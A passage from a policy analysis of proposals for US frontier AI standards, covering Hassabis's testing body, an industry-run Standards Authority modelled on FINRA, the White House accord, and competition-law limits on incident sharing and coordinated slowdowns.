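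The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Writing about OpenAI's similar proposal, Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal tests and assessors that replace them exist. A law could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is running. Losing the variety among state laws would matter less than it seems, because the same few companies have to obey all of them. A developer that must report to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California, so researchers would struggle to work out which deadline produces better reports.

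## Proposals for one common standards body, and the objections

While Congress considered a federal law, the largest developers began planning a standards body of their own. The idea gained momentum on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a body to test the most capable models before release, including foreign and open-weight models.

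Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models to the standards body for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as frontier models, and would exempt the rest. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Hassabis suggested revising the tests about every three months and eventually keeping some of them secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough.

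Developers had a practical reason to want such a body. In June, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was among those who endorsed his plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, Fortune (2026) reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

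### How the plan lost its public regulator

Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, as 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

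On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight on a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, they had not announced a launch.

Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies have been holding talks since July. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would

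- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. 李 adds that its membership rules were also undecided, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Those powers would determine whether the authority could expel a member or publish a failed test, or could only issue guidelines.

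The federal testing centre in the Commerce Department is not equipped to fill the gap. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent leader for months. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some members of the working group want the new authority to run its own tests because they think the centre lacks the resources to test thoroughly.

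### What FINRA gets from its public regulator

The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that brokers fund through membership fees. It writes and enforces rules for them, licenses people who sell securities and watches the market for manipulation, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, and a broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

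Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. A developer that failed a private authority's test could leave the authority and release its model anyway. Customers or insurers might insist on membership, as the nuclear industry's insurer in effect did with INPO. But INPO's members also had a government regulator that could shut down their plants.

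FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it could lose any one of them without much damage to its budget. If three AI companies each paid a third of a standards body's budget, a company that left after a harsh finding would take a third of the budget with it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend a single agreement that commits each developer to several years of funding and to giving access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

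Supervision by the SEC also matters for competition law. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled for a Dallas securities dealer who had sued the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct phone lines to him and wouldn't tell him why, and the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In 1975, the court rejected a suit over the exchange's fixed commissions, largely because the SEC did supervise those. An AI authority with no public regulator overseeing it would be more like the exchange in the 1963 case. If it refused to certify a developer's model, the developer could argue that its competitors had shut it out and that no independent body had reviewed their reasons.

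Even a public regulator can miss misconduct. FINRA and its predecessor oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, and the SEC examined it several times, but neither had uncovered the fraud he ran from the same company when he confessed in December 2008. AI evaluators would face a similar problem if they saw only the models and records that a developer chose to show them.

### The White House accord

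The federal government has meanwhile settled for a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The 308-word text calls for developers to follow safety protocols and monitor themselves, according to Emirates 24|7's *Silicon Valley AI founders back Trump's self-policing AI safety plan*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on deadlines on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. The companies share these arrangements, but each decides the content of its own standards. Because they hire their own auditors, the audits may also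 be lenient, as they were in Gujarat. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the draft order, but both companies signed the accord, perhaps because it requires so little of them.

### Whether the leaders would shut out their rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories stay ahead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, had accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture*, in which companies get rules that serve their own interests. Sacks also considers fears of existential risk exaggerated, a view that makes any burden on smaller companies look harder to justify.

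Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere's framework scored lowest in the comparison of twelve developers. But he is right that common rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If preparing a model for review cost a hypothetical $10 million, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 10% for one that takes in $100 million.

Established companies have also used safety standards against competitors. In 1980, the American association that writes the model electrical code was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which was rejected by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from competition law for this. Whether or not plastic pipes were safe enough, people recruited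 to vote against them were poorly placed to judge.

The usual reply is that Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most start-ups would have nothing to submit. He also wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. That helps, but the private version may start without some of the companies it will later bind. According to 李, the working group didn't expect Meta and many open-source developers to join the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover their models once those models were capable enough. These developers would then face tests their competitors had designed.

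Exempting everyone below the frontier also creates a safety problem. Suppose a model needs a benchmark score of 50 to count as frontier this year, and 80 next year because the best models have improved. A start-up that releases a model scoring 60 next year is exempt, although the authority considered a score of 50 dangerous enough to test a year earlier. Hassabis himself warned that dangerous abilities could reach open-source models within 18 months. A threshold based on a fixed level of danger would catch such a model but bring more small companies under the rules each year. Public money for their tests would reduce the burden and cost far less than letting dangerous models go untested.

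### Whether developers would write weak rules for themselves

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. David Robinson, who until recently helped lead safety work at OpenAI, told Emirates 24|7 that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". The same objection applies to a private authority whose members control its rules.

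How much control developers have over a common standards body depends partly on its voting rule. Suppose three developers must set a limit on a model's success rate in a simulated network intrusion, above which it needs stronger safeguards. The first would vote for any limit of 10% or higher, the second for 30% or higher, and the third for 50% or higher. If all three must agree, the limit is 50%, which requires nothing new of any of them. A majority could agree on 30%, and an independent board might choose 10%. The White House has asked the industry to reach consensus before the government steps in, which gives the most reluctant companies the third developer's power to block a stricter limit.

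An independent board isn't a complete solution either. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. As a remedy, they propose that standards be written without industry money, that developers fund shared testing tools, and that institutions serving the public interest run the evaluations.

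This split would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would require enough neutral funding to attract people who can earn far more at an AI company. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry for that reason. A compulsory levy, collected and distributed by a public agency, could provide enough money while keeping the funding neutral, but creating one requires a law.

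OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. But legislators could treat a private authority as a reason to delay those safeguards. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

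Voluntary rules can also leave cautious developers at a commercial disadvantage. If three developers agree to delay models that fail a test, none can take customers from the other two by releasing one early. A fourth developer outside the agreement still can, and it gains more as the agreement becomes stricter. The members therefore have a reason to keep their rules weak until a law binds every developer.

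### Three kinds of agreement under competition law

American competition law forbids companies from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge many others by the *rule of reason*, weighing what an agreement does to competition. The legal risk for developers differs a lot depending on whether they agree to share information about failures, to use the same tests or to slow down.

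**Sharing incident data.** Anthropic could have warned Google directly about the open connection in Irregular's tests without raising prices or reducing choice for customers. Sharing is riskier when a report includes prices, release dates or what an unreleased model can do, because competitors could use these details to align their plans. An independent body could remove them before passing the report on.

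Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for this kind of sharing. It would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American developers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. OpenAI says that it can cooperate on safety without an exemption. It may be right, but a narrow exemption would still give cautious company lawyers one less reason to hold back a warning.

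Companies in many industries set technical standards together, and one antitrust expert in the US Chamber of Commerce's debate thought a standards organisation could work within current law. The main danger is that members design a test that their own products pass and a competitor's fails for reasons unrelated to safety. The standards body could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, letting non-members comment and appeal, and accepting any safeguard that achieves the required result. Accepting any such safeguard would also leave developers free to try new ones.

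**Agreeing to slow down** carries by far the greatest legal risk, because the companies would be agreeing to produce less or to produce later. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

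Amodei wrote in September that coordinating the pace of development would need an exemption, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements are part of a lawsuit in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, which don't establish that they made an agreement. Reports suggest that the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concern safety measures, not a pact to slow down.

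Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and that they sounded like "moat digging" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but still propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

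The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One worried that officials would have to weigh lost competition against safety without the authority or expertise to do so. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous answers without saying how many people took part, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

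How a court views a safety rule could depend on its wording. Three developers might agree not to release a model that can break into a simulated network until their safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts. A developer that already meets this threshold could release at once, and the others would have a reason to catch up. If the three instead agreed to release nothing for six months, the best-prepared developer would also have to wait and would gain nothing from its work on safeguards. Both agreements could delay the same model by six months, but the first keeps the companies competing on safety and would be much easier to defend under the rule of reason.

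A public regulator would change this more than any clever wording could. If a law or agency orders developers to delay a dangerous model, each is obeying the government, and they don't need an agreement with one another. The stalling of the federal version therefore set back the slowdown more than any other part of Hassabis's plan.

### How much agreement there is

Experts supported many common safety practices before most frameworks existed. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that developers might adopt, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with every item. Testing models for dangerous abilities, having outsiders audit them and assessing risks before release each had the support of 98% of respondents.

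The survey is limited evidence because the researchers chose whom to ask, many of those asked worked for the companies concerned, and nearly half didn't reply. A respondent could also support outside audits and still want each developer to choose its own auditor and method. The survey therefore gives more support for common expectations about which kinds of work developers should do than for common methods. It also came before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds about how much freedom developers should have.

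More recently, in November 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere also backed an appeal in Paris for comparable tests of frontier models and a common way to classify incidents, according to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*. Cohere's support suggests that Gomez objects more to his competitors writing the rules than to common tests. But the appeal has no sanctions or binding deadlines, so the companies risked little by signing it, and it lets developers largely decide what access outsiders get to their models.

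Governments disagree about who should be in charge. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must* reports that in September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding international oversight to replace self-regulation. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to assemble a coalition of countries willing to regulate. At Buckingham Palace on 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of principles under which developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. An American body run by three companies would struggle to win these governments' trust, even if its tests were good.

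### Which functions leave room for different methods

| Proposed function | What developers would have in common | What they could still do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Definitions, deadlines and format | Choose all their own tests and safeguards |
| Qualifying auditors | Minimum skill and independence | Work with auditors who use different methods |
| Defining voluntary commitments | What a promise such as "external testing" means | Decide what to promise |
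| Testing before release | The tasks, tools and number of attempts | Choose safeguards, and run extra tests |
| Coordinating a slowdown | When to pause and when to resume | Try different safeguards during the pause |

Common incident reports would help learning the most while limiting variety the least. They would work even if the authority could never punish anyone, as long as members reported honestly. Common qualifications for auditors could also leave plenty of room for variety, unless they required every auditor to follow the same checklist, which would make correlated failures more likely.

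Testing before release needs the most care. Developers would have strong reasons to focus on the official tests and drop others, especially once a model had to pass them to enter the American market. The authority could counter this by paying outside teams to find dangers its tests missed and adding the best of their tests at the next quarterly revision. Keeping the official tests secret makes this harder, because outsiders can't look for flaws in them. Publishing each test after it is retired would let outsiders see what it missed, but only after developers had relied on it.

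Nguyen and colleagues would rather have the body certify how developers test and monitor their models than whether a given model passed on a given day. Models change quickly, and certifying a sound process would let developers use different methods. But a process certificate would be harder to award fairly, since a developer can follow a thorough process and still release a dangerous model.

It is undecided whether the authority should run its own tests, and that choice also matters here. If it did, it would compete with the outside testers it is supposed to support, and its members might accept only its results. If it only set minimum conditions for testers, several could examine the same model in different ways, and the authority could look into any disagreements.
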